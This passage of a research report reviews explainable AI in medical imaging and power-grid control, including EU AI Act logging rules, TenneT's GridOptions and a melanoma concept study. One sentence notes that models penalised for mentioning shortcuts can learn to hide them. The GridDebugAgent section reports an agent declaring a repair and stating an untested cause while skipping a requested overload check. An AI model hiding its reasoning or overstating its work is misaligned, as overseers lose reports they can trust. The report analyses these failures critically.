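Belmonte and colleagues used the public BraTS 2020 scans. They trained nnU-Net, a widely used segmentation network, on 50 cases of high-grade glioma, an aggressive brain tumour, and tested it on 20 others. They tried 21 values of the rules' lower threshold on every test case.

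| Outline | Compared with | Mean Dice | Median Dice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules, threshold fixed at 0.88 | Expert | 0.828 | 0.858 |
| Rules, best threshold for each case | Expert | 0.856 | 0.907 |
| Network | Expert | 0.859 | 0.915 |
| Rules, best threshold for each case | Network | 0.850 | 0.926 |

The rules nearly match the network in the second row, but only because the program used the expert's outline to choose each threshold. A new patient has no such outline. In the last row, the program chooses the threshold that best matches the network's outline, which would work for a new patient. But the score in that row measures agreement with the network, and Belmonte and colleagues do not compare these outlines with the expert's, so the experiment does not show how accurate the method is for new patients.

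They take close agreement as a sign that two independent methods have found almost the same tumour. The methods are not fully independent, since one was tuned to match the other. But tuning one threshold could not make the rules fit a completely different shape, so agreement is still some evidence.

The program stores each result with the operation, inputs and settings that produced it. It identifies the result by a hash of those three items, so changing a threshold gives a new identifier to everything that depends on it. The hash does not cover the contents of the image file, so a hospital should store a separate hash of each scan.

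Repeating a calculation on 40 cases took 1.39 seconds instead of 52.5 because the program reused stored results. Reusing them isn't an independent check, so an auditor should start with an empty store. In the experiments that trained no network, the results were identical to the last bit across runs and machines.

Two networks trained on the same data can give different outlines, and therefore different thresholds, so an archive needs the trained network as well as the instructions for training it. Belmonte and colleagues call this variation an open problem.

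The rules also cannot explain how the network found the tumour, because they use one type of MRI image and the network uses four. Like a decision tree that imitates a network, they can reproduce the network's answer through different reasoning steps. Belmonte and colleagues have not yet tested whether physicians find the rules clear.

### What kind of explanation, and from which sources?

An auditor also needs to know what an explanation claims to be. The Explanation Ontology, which Chari (2024), in *An Ontology-Enabled Approach for User-Centered and Knowledge-Enabled Explanations of AI Systems*, describes in detail, defines 15 kinds of explanation and the parts that each requires. Three of them apply to the X-ray case:

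| Kind | Question | Required part | In the specimen record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace-based | What steps led to this result? | The sequence of steps that the system used | The widths, the ratio and R7 |
| Counterfactual | What if an input were different? | Other inputs and the result they give | A width of 12.0 cm gives no cardiomegaly |
| Scientific | Which studies support this? | Evidence from research | None, unless the guideline cites studies |

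The ontology states these conditions as axioms, so that a program can work out the kind from the parts. In simplified form, one of them is

TraceBasedExplanation ≡ Explanation ⊓ ∃basedOn.SystemTrace,

which defines a trace-based explanation as an explanation based on a system trace. The program checks that a trace exists but not that it is true, so an invented trace would get the same label. The label is still useful, because it tells the auditor which test to run. For a trace-based explanation, the auditor replays the steps, and for a counterfactual one, the auditor changes the input and runs the system again.

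Designers can also use the ontology before they build a system. *Explanation Ontology in Action* (Chari et al., 2020) recommends collecting users' questions first, matching each question to a kind of explanation, and then listing what the system must supply. In the paper's diabetes example, a clinician asks what would change if the patient had a risk factor for cardiovascular disease. The system needs to store the added risk factor, apply the treatment guideline again and record the new drug recommendation. In a related study with clinicians, more than half of the explanations needed were either contextual, such as facts about the patient's wider condition, or "everyday", drawing on a doctor's experience, and a log of rules alone would contain neither kind.

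Provenance standards describe where each piece of information came from. The best known is PROV, which W3C published in 2013. It distinguishes entities, such as a file or a measurement, from the activities that produce them and the agents responsible. Part of the specimen record would read:

- The ratio 0.58 *was generated by* calculation 1.
- Calculation 1 *used* the heart width 14.5 cm and the chest width 25.0 cm.
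- The heart width 12.0 cm *was a revision of* the heart width 14.5 cm.
- The heart width 12.0 cm *was attributed to* radiologist 118.

Engineers can also follow these links in the other direction. If they find a fault in HeartMeasure 3.2, they can list every measurement it produced and every report that used one. PROV does not test whether a measurement was right.

A model's written reasoning cannot replace such a record, because the reasoning may omit what the model did. For example, a model penalised in training for mentioning shortcuts in its reasoning can learn to take them without mentioning them.

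### Logging, oversight and explanation under the EU AI Act

Four articles of the EU AI Act are most relevant to checking an explanation later. One of them, described on the European Commission's *Article 12* page, requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use.

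Article 13 requires the system to be transparent enough for deployers, the organisations that use it, "to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately" (activeMind.legal, *Article 13*). The provider must also supply clear instructions, including, where relevant, how to collect and interpret the logs.

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires AI systems to be designed so that people can oversee them. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

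Article 86 gives a person affected by certain decisions a right to an explanation from the deployer. The explanation must cover the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision, according to the European Commission's *Article 86* page. The right applies only to high-risk systems listed in Annex III of the Act, except those under point 2 (critical infrastructure).

In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the duties for high-risk systems. In December 2026, Articles 12 to 14 therefore do not yet apply to either of these uses:

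| | Safety component in electricity supply | AI medical device |
|---|---|---|
| Why it is high-risk | Annex III, point 2 | Article 6(1) and Annex I, if device law requires outside assessment |
| Articles 12, 13 and 14 apply from | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Right to an explanation under Article 86 | Excluded | None, unless Annex III also lists the use |

Under the amended definition, a control-room program is a safety component only if it is meant to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure could endanger them. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that tools used solely for purposes such as performance optimisation or convenience do not count. A program that warns operators about dangerous overloads would probably qualify, but one that only looks for cheaper generation schedules might not, unless its failure could put people or property at risk.

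Medical devices may have fewer duties than the table suggests. By 2 August 2027, the European Commission must specify where existing product law already gives equal or better protection, and it can then limit duties such as logging for those products.

A provider that puts a model on the market before the relevant date can keep selling identical units without meeting the new requirements until the design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design has not changed significantly.

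Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, but Article 6, which defines high-risk systems, was postponed, so it is unclear whether anyone can rely on Article 86 before December 2027. Article 86 would rarely help the people in this report's examples. A grid safety system that causes a household to lose power falls under the exclusion, and a medical device that reads a patient's X-ray usually falls outside Annex III. Emergency triage is one exception, because Annex III lists it separately.

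The patient may instead have a right to an explanation under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. AlgoSoc explains that Article 86 applies only where the GDPR does not already provide that right. The GDPR right covers decisions based solely on automated processing, so it may not apply if a radiologist really examines the film.

### Transparency guidance in the United States

In 2024, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the Canadian and British regulators published non-binding transparency principles for medical devices that use machine learning. The principles call for clear information about a device's intended use, development, performance and limits, and about its logic only when that is available.

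US law also gives some developers a stronger reason to explain their software, because certain software that advises clinicians is not a medical device if the clinician can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The FDA's guidance on clinical decision support, revised in January 2026, describes the information developers should provide to allow that review. Software that analyses medical images does not qualify for the exemption, so a chest X-ray model remains a device however well it explains its output.

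### What none of these rules requires

None of these rules requires the specimen record. Article 12 lists minimum log fields only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places. Those fields include the times of use, the reference database and the people who verified a match. For a grid or hospital system, the Act states the log's purposes but not its fields, so a provider could argue that times, errors and model versions are enough. Technical standards may specify the fields, but delays in writing those standards were one reason for postponing the duties.

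The rules also don't require a provider to store measured concepts, name the rules that fired, or let an outsider replay a decision. They don't require anyone to test whether an explanation is faithful, so a fluent account of the "main elements" of a decision might satisfy Article 86 even if the network relied on something else.

No rule requires symbolic knowledge either. The amended Act's separate codes for symbolic AI and machine learning only describe which technologies an assessment body is qualified to examine. An assessor of a neuro-symbolic system would presumably need both codes.

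Articles 19 and 26 require logs to be kept for at least six months, unless other law says otherwise, but a patient may discover a missed diagnosis years later. A hospital that wants to replay the decision should therefore specify in its contract with the provider which fields the record will contain, and how long the record and the old model and rule files will be kept.

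## How are grid rules and human operators combined in power systems?

A transmission system operator runs the high-voltage grid that carries electricity across a country or region. Its control room staff watch three main quantities. Frequency shows whether generation matches demand. Voltage has to stay close to its nominal value at every bus, a point where lines, generators and loads connect. Engineers usually express voltage "per unit", where 1.00 is the nominal value and the permitted range is typically 0.95 to 1.05. Line loading is the flow on a line as a share of what the line can carry without overheating.

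Even when all readings are normal, the grid must be able to survive the loss of any single component, which engineers call the N-1 rule. Suppose two identical lines run side by side, each with a limit of 100 MW and a flow of 60 MW. If one fails, the other has to carry all 120 MW, which is 20 MW over its limit, and it may fail too. The operator therefore has to reduce the total flow to 100 MW while both lines are still working.

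*Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making* (Koster, 2025) draws on work at TenneT, which runs the high-voltage grid in the Netherlands and large parts of Germany, to describe the remedies available to operators. Operators usually start by switching connections inside substations, which sends power along other routes. They can also pay producers to change their output, but this takes lengthy communication with outside companies. In a critical situation, they may temporarily give up some backup capacity. Any of these remedies can create a new problem. For example, a switching action that relieves one line may overload another or disturb nearby voltages. After an unexpected failure, the operator may have only minutes to choose.

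Grid software has one advantage over medical software, which is that equations describe much of what the operator has to check. For every bus i, a power-flow program solves

Pᵢ = Vᵢ Σ Vⱼ [Gᵢⱼ cos(θᵢ − θⱼ) + Bᵢⱼ sin(θᵢ − θⱼ)],

where Pᵢ is the power that enters the grid at the bus, V is voltage, θ is the voltage's phase angle, and G and B describe the connections between buses. A similar equation covers reactive power, which operators use to raise or lower voltages. The program then calculates the loading of every line, so an engineer can test an action before anyone carries it out.

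Power flow analysis describes a steady state, and Meng, Liu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Human-Supervised Artificial Intelligence Researchers in Electric Power Systems* that it cannot establish on its own whether the grid will stay stable after a disturbance. That takes a separate, slower analysis, and engineers have trained neural networks to give a faster answer.

### Readable rules for stability

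When a short circuit occurs on a line, nearby generators speed up or slow down relative to the others. If protection equipment clears the fault quickly, the generators usually synchronize again. If they don't, parts of the grid can separate or shut down. Transient stability is the ability to recover from such a fault.

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *An Interpretable Power System Transient Stability Assessment Method with Expert Guiding Neural-Regression-Tree*, trained a neural network to predict transient stability and a surrogate tree to explain the predictions. They simulated 2,000 severe fault cases on a simplified regional grid in China with 15 generators and 85 buses, using 1,500 for training and 500 for testing. The network takes 515 measurements as input, such as generator angles, bus voltages and loads.

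An ordinary tree compares one measurement at a time with a threshold, which suits electrical relations badly. Wang and colleagues therefore gave the tree eight extra inputs. The equations of a real grid are too complex to yield short formulas, so they took the terms from a textbook system with two generators and three buses, which obeys the same basic laws:

- the sine and cosine of a generator's power angle, which measures how far its rotor is ahead of a reference
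- the two components of the current at a bus, calculated from its load, voltage and angle
- active and reactive load, each multiplied by the voltage and by the voltage squared

One component of the current is (P cos θ + Q sin θ) / V, where P is active load, Q is reactive load, V is voltage and θis the voltage angle. For a bus with P = 0.8, Q = 0.3 and θ = 0, this component rises from 0.8 to 1.0 when the voltage falls from 1.0 to 0.8, so the same load draws 25% more current. A decision tree can test the current in one step if it is given as an input, but needs several steps to approximate it from load and voltage alone. A high current also means something to an engineer, unlike a high value of an arbitrary formula such as the exponential of an angle.

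The tree learns to reproduce the network's probability of stability and not just its yes-or-no verdict. To make the network easier to imitate, training minimises

prediction error + σ × estimated average depth of the tree,

where a larger σ favours a network that a shallow tree can follow. Depth has no slope for training to use, so a second network, far larger than the first, estimates it from the first network's 126,452 parameters. The choice of σ matters a great deal:

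| σ | Network accuracy | Tree accuracy | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 97.1% | 83.2% | 84.7% |
| 0.1 | 95.3% | 88.2% | 91.3% |
| 1 | 94.3% | 92.6% | 97.1% |
| 10 | 86.9% | 84.6% | 97.4% |
| 100 | 42.1% | 43.0% | 99.1% |

Raising σ from 0.01 to 1 reduces the number of test cases on which the tree contradicts the network from about 77 to about 15 out of 500, but the network makes about 14 more mistakes. Wang and colleagues treat σ = 1 as the best balance. The last row shows why an explanation shouldn't be judged by fidelity alone, because there the tree matches the network almost perfectly and both are wrong in most cases.

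Whether 14 extra mistakes are acceptable depends on what kind they are. A false alarm may lead an operator to pay for an unnecessary precaution, whereas a missed instability may leave the grid exposed to a blackout. Both errors count equally toward accuracy, so a utility would need the two error rates separately.

At σ = 1, this method had a fidelity of 97.1%, compared with 93.9% for an earlier method that also penalised tree depth. Expert knowledge accounts for only part of this improvement. In tests at σ = 0.01, the eight terms raised fidelity by about two percentage points, and better training of the depth estimate accounted for much of the rest. The stronger argument for the terms is that engineers can recognise them. Wang and colleagues say that the rules agree better with human thinking, but they did not test this by having operators read the rules.

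A control room that uses such a tree should at least hide the rule whenever the tree and the network disagree, because the rule then cannot explain the network's output. Even when they agree, the rule may not reflect how the network reached its output, as the loan trees in an earlier section showed.

Later researchers have also used decision trees to choose actions. *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) trains one to imitate a controller that switches connections in substations. The tree first tests how the buses are connected, so engineers can translate these tests into operating rules. In simulation, it performed as well as a random forest, which combines many trees and is much harder to read. But in one scenario, a line's loading rose above 120% of its limit. The paper suggests that the tree may not distinguish small differences in the state of the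 grid. It recommends blocking forbidden actions, testing each action against the loss of a component, and falling back to cautious operation in unfamiliar conditions.

Symbolic regression searches for an equation instead of a tree. *A Review on Symbolic Regression in Power Systems* (2025) compares three such methods on a single generator connected to a very large grid. All three methods closely followed the generator's true motion after a small disturbance. An engineer can compare the resulting equation with the known physics term by term, which is a stronger check than reading a tree. However, a single generator is an easy case, so this result is little evidence of how the methods would perform on a grid with 85 buses.

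### A graph of equipment and operating rules

An operator may learn from a stability rule that the current at a bus is too high. A program needs a description of the equipment to find out which breakers serve that bus, or whether a crew is working on one of its lines. *A survey on the development status and application prospects of knowledge graph* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2020) reviewed earlier power ontologies, including one for analysing substation alarms, and found that most covered a single domain. It listed dispatch, the control room's work of directing generation and flows, as a future use.

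*Towards Cyber-Physical Cognition* (Sankaranarayanan, Mandulak and colleagues, 2026) combines electrical and communication equipment in one graph. The graph uses classes from the Common Information Model for the electrical equipment, such as buses, lines, generators and loads. The communication equipment is mainly remote terminal units, which send measurements from substations to the control room. Each of these units has a score for how exposed it is to a cyberattack.

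Queries to the graph answered all 14 test questions. Some need only one domain, such as how many buses have a generator. Others need both, such as which buses that supply customers depend on poorly secured terminal units. An operator might ask this after a cyberattack warning, to learn which readings to doubt. SHACL checks confirmed that every bus had a voltage and an angle and that every line had two ends, and a reasoner found no contradictions.

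The largest test grid had 118 buses. Its graph contained 4,215 statements, or 6,186 after the reasoner added its conclusions. Building and validating it took 9.8 seconds, and simple queries took about 9 milliseconds. Queries on a 39-bus grid stayed about as fast while the researchers added, removed and changed equipment. All the data came from simulators, and no operators took part.

A graph can pass these checks and still lead to false conclusions. This one links a bus to its terminal unit with the relation "sameAs", which in this logical language means that two names refer to one thing. A program can then infer that the terminal unit has the bus's nominal voltage of several hundred kilovolts, and that the bus has an internet address. The reasoner would report a contradiction only if the ontology also stated that nothing is both a bus and a communication device. If a utility linked one terminal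 unit to two buses in this way, the program would merge the two buses into one. Replacing "sameAs" with a relation called "monitors" would let users answer the same questions without these false conclusions.

Sankaranarayanan and colleagues did not test any dispatch rules, although these would probably be the graph's most useful addition for an operator. Consider an invented rule that no plan may reconnect a line while a crew is working on it. The graph might contain these facts:

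- Line 7 *has status* under maintenance.
- Breaker 12 *connects* line 7.
- Plan 3 *closes* breaker 12.

A program can use the rule and these facts to reject plan 3 and show the operator why. A power-flow program could approve the same plan, because reconnecting the line may well reduce the load on the others and its equations don't account for the crew. A control room therefore needs both kinds of check. The rejection also depends on someone having entered the maintenance work in the graph, so an out-of-date graph is dangerous.

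### From a line outage to a verified repair

A language model can turn an operator's request into a series of calculations, but it is unreliable at doing the calculations itself. Rojas, Albassam and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids*, asked Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 to calculate the power flows in a 118-bus grid. Without a solver, their average error was between 54 and 99 MW per line. When the same models called a power-flow program, the average error was less than 0.003 MW.

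Rojas and colleagues therefore propose that a system should report a number only if a trusted program produced it and the result passes a separate check. The check calculates how far each value is outside its limit. For example, a voltage of 1.09 with a limit of 1.05 has a violation of 0.04. The result passes only if every violation is within a set tolerance. If the result fails, the system must report the failure rather than invent an answer.

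Their GridDebugAgent applies this to faults. It uses GPT-4o to choose actions and a program called PandaPower to calculate their effects. In the published example, a user asks it to disconnect line 2–3 and report any voltage violations or overloads:

1. The agent saves a copy of the network, disconnects the line and runs the power flow.
2. The voltage check reports 1.070 at bus 5 and 1.090 at bus 7, both above the limit of 1.05.
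3. The agent lowers the voltage settings of two generators to 1.05.
4. It runs the power flow again, and the voltage check finds no violations.

The agent then reports that the network is repaired and that the outage caused the high voltages. An engineer can confirm that the voltages are repaired by repeating step 4. The claim about the cause has no such support, because the agent never checked the voltages before it disconnected the line. Another example in the same paper provides some evidence against the claim, since a standard 14-bus network with no outage has the same voltages of 1.070 and 1.090 at buses 5 and 7. If both examples use that network, the high voltages were there before the outage.

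This describes the actions accurately but adds an untested explanation. An operator who believes the explanation might reconnect line 2–3 and expect the voltages to fall. Running the power flow on the saved copy would test it in seconds. A check that only compares numbers with solver outputs cannot catch the mistake, because every number in the sentence is right.

The example also shows a check for voltage but none for overloads, although the user asked about both. It does not test whether the repaired network would survive another failure, or whether the generators would stay in step during the change. "No violations" therefore applies only to the limits that the agent tested.

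Rojas and colleagues ran 39 scenarios, 13 on each of three standard networks. They counted a repair as successful only if PandaPower converged and found no remaining violations, regardless of what the agent wrote.

| Network | Repaired by language model alone | Repaired by GridDebugAgent | Violations before and after GridDebugAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 buses | 0 of 13 | 8 of 13 | 48 → 8 |
| 30 buses | 3 of 13 | 6 of 13 | 128 → 67 |
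| 57 buses | 0 of 13 | 3 of 13 | 321 → 162 |

GridDebugAgent repaired 17 cases, and the language model alone repaired three. The language model had only one attempt and no simulator, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the solver from that of repeated attempts. GPT-4o is also an old model by December 2026, and a current one might do better. The decline from eight repairs to three is still a concern because national grids have far more than 57 buses.

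The low success rate is tolerable because a test after each action shows whether the repair worked. The test showed that 22 cases were still unrepaired, and an operator can take over such cases. Falsely reporting them as repaired would be much worse.

### Advice, approval and a choice of plans

Control rooms can divide the work between the program and the operator in several ways. In the most cautious design, the program gives advice but has no access to the controls. The operator decides what to do and carries it out, for example by telephoning a substation, so a bad recommendation can do harm only if the operator follows it.

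In another design, the program prepares an action and waits for approval. Rojas and colleagues separate read tools, which fetch data or run a calculation, from write tools, which change a schedule or send a command. An agent can use read tools freely, but write tools should require safeguards such as simulation, rule checks or a person's confirmation. *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (2026) lists human oversight, traceability and role-based access rights among the requirements for grid operators. Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos, who describe a control-room system in *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (2026), have published its code, prompts and tests so that others can repeat the evaluation on their own networks.

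Approving a program's suggestion saves time but requires little of the operator. Koster describes how reliable automation makes operators more likely to act on a wrong suggestion, or to miss a problem because the program gave no alert. Operators who mostly approve ready-made answers may also lose the skill to find their own, and junior operators may never acquire it.

A program can instead offer several plans with the evidence for and against each. Here is an invented example:

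| Plan | Highest line loading now | Highest loading after any one failure | Switching actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 92% | 118% | 0 |
| A | 88% | 103% | 1 |
| B | 85% | 96% | 4 |
| C | 90% | 105% | 3 |

Plan C is worse than plan A in every column, so the program can drop it. Plan A needs only one action but would leave a small overload after a failure. Plan B meets the N-1 rule but requires the operator to coordinate four actions. The choice between them depends on things the table leaves out, such as how busy the control room is and whether a storm is coming.

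This evidence is easy to audit because an engineer can rerun the power flow for each plan. Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems*, distinguish testable evidence from a story that merely makes an outcome sound reasonable. The table doesn't explain how the program found the plans, but an operator choosing between them mostly needs to know what each would do. The table also can't show a better plan that the program missed.

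### GridOptions at TenneT

TenneT uses this design in GridOptions, one of the first AI tools for decision support in a transmission control room. The tool looks up to 24 hours ahead and suggests ways to prevent overloads by switching connections in substations. It searches for plans that differ from one another and do well on several goals, including simple switching and low line loading, both now and after a failure. Operators make every decision and carry out every action.

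An operator first checks which lines will be overloaded, and at what hours, if nothing changes. The operator then adds the suggested plans to the table, compares them, opens the detailed line loadings for the best one, and checks a drawing of the substation to see which switches to operate.

Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025), in *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, tested GridOptions with all eight senior operators who use it. Each operator had a separate session in the control room, worked through 11 small tasks and answered a questionnaire about trust and acceptance. Three of them came back for a second session with a few broader tasks, followed by standard questionnaires on usability and workload. All scores run from 0 to 100:

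| Measure | Score | Operators |
|---|---|---|
| Task success | 90 | 8 |
| Trust and acceptance | 69.2 | 8 |
| Usability | 91.7 | 3 |
| Workload | 0.0 | 3 |
| Match with the expected way of using the tool | 100 | 3 |
| Consistency between operators | 99.3 | 3 |

No operator failed a task. Four needed no help, two asked a question about the substation drawings, and two asked for help more often. The operators had little experience with AI tools and were neutral about relying on them, but were positive about what AI could do for their work.

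Including the whole user group is a strength because it rules out the possibility that only enthusiasts took part. But the usability score of 91.7 comes from only the three returning operators. Viebahn and colleagues picked two because they had done especially well in the first session, and the third because that operator had done less well. They wanted to avoid measuring unfamiliarity with the tool, so the score is not an estimate for all eight operators.

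The task score measured only whether operators could find the right steps in the program, so an operator could score 100 and still choose a poor plan for the grid. All three operators had a workload score of zero, probably because the tasks were easy and unhurried, unlike work in a control room after a sudden failure. Viebahn and colleagues acknowledge that stress could change the results.

The most serious gap is that the test included no case in which the tool gave poor advice. Viebahn and colleagues justify the design by writing that showing evidence for and against several options reduces both over-reliance and under-reliance. The study did not show this, because over-reliance can be detected only when the advice is wrong. The operators sometimes skipped the substation drawing because they already knew the switching actions. This was harmless in the test, but might not be if a plan contained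 an unusual or mistaken action.

The study also had no comparison group. Nobody used a version with a single recommendation, or one without the supporting evidence, so the scores cannot show whether the explanations had any effect. The moderate trust score of 69.2 is also hard to interpret, because it could be too much trust or too little depending on how often the tool is right.

### Planning together with the program

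GridOptions sends information in only one direction, so if an operator likes most of a plan but wants to leave one substation alone, the tool cannot take that into account. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) adds that GridOptions will have to work with other control-room tools and cover periods from planning to real time.

Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos (2026), in *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support*, designed a follow-up that lets operators steer the search. In two sessions at TenneT, they asked operators to think aloud as they worked. The operators' decisions depended strongly on the time available and the uncertainty of the forecast. As an event approaches, the forecast becomes more certain, but there is less time to act. Koster and colleagues therefore designed three ways of working:

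| When | Forecast uncertainty | What the operator does | What the program does | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real time | Low | Limits the search to one region and less than five minutes | Searches quickly within those limits | One plan |
| Same day | Medium | Keeps the good parts of a plan and asks for more | Searches for further steps | A set of plans to apply in stages |
| Day before | High | Chooses which forecasts to prepare for | Tests each forecast's plans against the other forecasts | Several families of plans |

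For example, the overload might occur in different places under two weather forecasts for the next day. The program finds plans for each forecast, and the operator asks it to test them under the other one. If a plan works under both, the operator can prepare it without knowing which forecast is right. Otherwise, the operator can wait or combine several steps.

In this design, the operator writes temporary rules, such as "leave this substation as it is", and the program treats them as hard constraints. The operator can then explain part of the final plan from personal knowledge. But a careless constraint can exclude the best plan, and the remaining options will look just as well supported. The program should therefore store each constraint with the plan, and ideally show what the best plan would have been without it. Otherwise, an auditor could blame the search for missing a better plan that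 the operator's constraint had excluded.

Koster and colleagues produced a prototype of the screens, not a working system. They did not measure whether the prototype leads to faster or better decisions.

AI4REALNET, a European project on AI for electricity grids, railways and air traffic, helped fund both TenneT studies. CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, the official report on the project up to September 2025, distinguishes three levels of control: full human control, a middle level where people and AI learn from each other, and full AI control. GridOptions belongs to the first level, and the follow-up design moves towards the second.

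By then, the project had defined 12 test scenarios and 62 performance measures, along with procedures for measuring operators' trust and workload. CORDIS reports no results from operators, but it does report that an agent trained to imitate good decisions outperformed agents that learned by trial and error, "ensuring explainability and safety". Better performance is not evidence that operators understand an agent, so the explainability claim needs a separate test.

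Bessa's *AINETUS* presents the project's open-source platform, which combines a grid simulator, AI assistants and a screen for operators. One component is designed to predict when an AI agent is about to fail, which could help operators decide when to check a recommendation more closely. The partners planned to bring the components together at RTE, the French transmission operator, in April 2026, and the project runs until March 2027.

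## How are clinicians and explicit concepts combined in medical imaging?

A grid operator can run a power flow to test a suggested plan before acting on it, but a dermatologist looking at a mole has no such program, and a biopsy result arrives later, if at all. The dermatologist has to check the suggestion against the image, and named concepts give them something specific to look for.

### Four things a clinician can do

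Suppose a system's rule is that two warning signs in a mole mean melanoma. It reports melanoma because it found grey patterns and black dots near the edge.

The dermatologist can read the signs and judge whether they support the diagnosis. A heat map alone gives less information. Ali and colleagues point out that a map highlighting the edge of a lung nodule doesn't show whether the network responded to spikes, lobulation, an irregular margin or texture.

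If the system marks where it found each sign, the dermatologist can also check those locations and might find that the "black dots" are a hair. *Exploring the clinical value of concept-based AI explanations in gastrointestinal disease detection* (2025) describes an endoscopy model for which heat maps of single concepts suggested that it treated medical instruments as evidence of a normal image. When the researchers pasted instruments into images that had none, accuracy on abnormal images fell from 94.3% to 78.3%. A different concept method had rated instruments as unimportant for the "normal" class, so a reader who relied on that method alone would have missed the problem.

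A third option is to correct a sign. If the dermatologist deletes the black dots, one sign is left and the answer changes to nevus, a harmless mole. Clinicians in the reader studies of melanoma, lung nodules and cancer staging described below did not have this option.

Finally, the dermatologist can reject the diagnosis, which is possible with any system, whether or not it uses concepts. But if the dermatologist doesn't mark which sign was wrong, the developers can't tell what to fix.

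### A melanoma system built on dermatologists' criteria

The two-sign rule comes from Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*. They compiled ten signs of melanoma and eight signs of a nevus from the medical literature and from dermatologists' comments. Several signs come in pairs:

| Where it applies | Points to melanoma | Points to a nevus |
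|---|---|---|
| Edge of the lesion | Radial lines or finger-like projections on part of the edge | The same around the whole edge |
| Palms and soles | Parallel lines on the skin's ridges | Parallel lines in the furrows |
| Scar from an earlier excision | Pigment extends beyond the scar | Pigment stays within the scar |

Chanda and colleagues call this list an ontology, though it works mainly as a shared vocabulary. The system's only inference is to count the signs.

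Next, 14 board-certified dermatologists labelled 3,611 dermoscopic images, which are magnified photographs of the skin. Biopsies had confirmed every diagnosis, and the dermatologists knew the results. They chose the signs that explained each diagnosis and outlined them. One dermatologist labelled all the images and the others labelled 200 to 300 lesions each, so every lesion had at least two annotators. Each image's labels included every sign that at least one of its annotators chose.

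A neural network then learned to predict the signs, and the system reports melanoma if it detects at least two melanoma signs. This is a strict bottleneck with a written rule as its final step. Training also penalised the network if its heat map for a sign differed from the region that the dermatologists had drawn:

total loss = error in the signs + 10 × (1 − overlap between heat map and drawn region).

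On test images, the system had a balanced accuracy (averaged over melanomas and nevi) of 81%. An ordinary network without the signs reached 80%, so the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy. The system's heat maps were 35.9 times as strong inside the lesion as outside it, compared with 4.1 times for the ordinary network, but the system's training directly rewarded this focus on the lesion. Chanda and colleagues also scrambled the highlighted pixels to see how much the output changed, and concluded that the explanations were faithful.

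One weakness of the labels is the nevus sign "melanoma simulator", which means a nevus that looks like a melanoma. A doctor can be sure of this only after a biopsy has ruled out melanoma, and the annotators had the biopsy results. One annotator chose the sign for most nevi, and it became the system's most common reason for calling a lesion a nevus. As an explanation, it means only that the lesion looks like melanoma but isn't, which gives a reader nothing to check. Many clinicians who later used the system disagreed with this explanation.

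### What 116 clinicians did with the explanations

Chanda and colleagues asked 116 clinicians, nearly all of them dermatologists, to diagnose 15 images each in three phases. In phase 1 the clinicians had no help and marked the signs themselves. In phase 2 they saw the system's diagnosis. In phase 3 they also saw the signs in words, outlines on the image, and a note on whether the evidence for each sign was strong or weak. The images stayed the same across phases, which were at least two weeks apart.

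| Measure | No AI | Diagnosis only | Diagnosis and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Agreement with the system | – | 77.1% | 79.5% |
| Agreement when the system was wrong | – | 63.0% | 67.9% |
| Confidence in own diagnosis (1 to 10) | – | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Trust in the system's diagnosis (1 to 10) | – | 6.7 | 7.0 |

Seeing the AI's diagnosis raised clinicians' accuracy by about six percentage points. Adding explanations raised it by another 0.9 points, which was not statistically significant. With the explanations, 52 clinicians did better, 34 did worse and 30 did the same.

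The paper reports significant increases of 12% in confidence and 18% in trust. The last two rows of the table, calculated from the paper's averages for strong and weak evidence, show increases of only about a quarter of a point on the scales, or 3.5%. The published percentages are probably averages of the percentage change for each image, which exaggerates the effect. For example, if a clinician's score goes from 2 to 4 on one image and from 4 to 2 on another, the changes of +100% and −50% average +25%, although the average score is unchanged.

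Clinicians' trust also did not depend on how certain the system was. They rated its diagnoses 6.95 on average when the evidence was strong and 6.96 when it was weak. The note about certainty did not make them more cautious about weak evidence, though it should have.

The increase in agreement with wrong diagnoses was not significant either, but the true change could be anything from a fall of 1.2 points to a rise of 10.9, so a serious increase in over-reliance remains possible. If the system was right on 81% of the images, the agreement figures imply that explanations added about 15 correct agreements and 9 wrong ones per 1,000 diagnoses. The net gain of 0.6 points is close to the measured 0.9. On these numbers, explanations made clinicians follow the system slightly more often but did not help them tell good advice from bad.

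The effect may depend on experience. Clinicians who regularly joined scientific discussions about dermoscopy gained more from the explanations. Those who rarely used dermoscopy did best with the plain diagnosis and lost the most accuracy when the explanations appeared. The correlation was weak, but doctors plausibly need to know the vocabulary used in the explanations to benefit from them.

Even doctors who know the vocabulary apply it differently. When two clinicians explained the same lesion in phase 1, the Dice index for their chosen signs averaged 0.28. The overlap between clinicians and the system was similar, at 0.27. When a clinician and the system both diagnosed melanoma, the clinician's trust tended to be higher if they had also chosen the same signs. A system may therefore gain trust by naming the signs a clinician would choose, without being more accurate.

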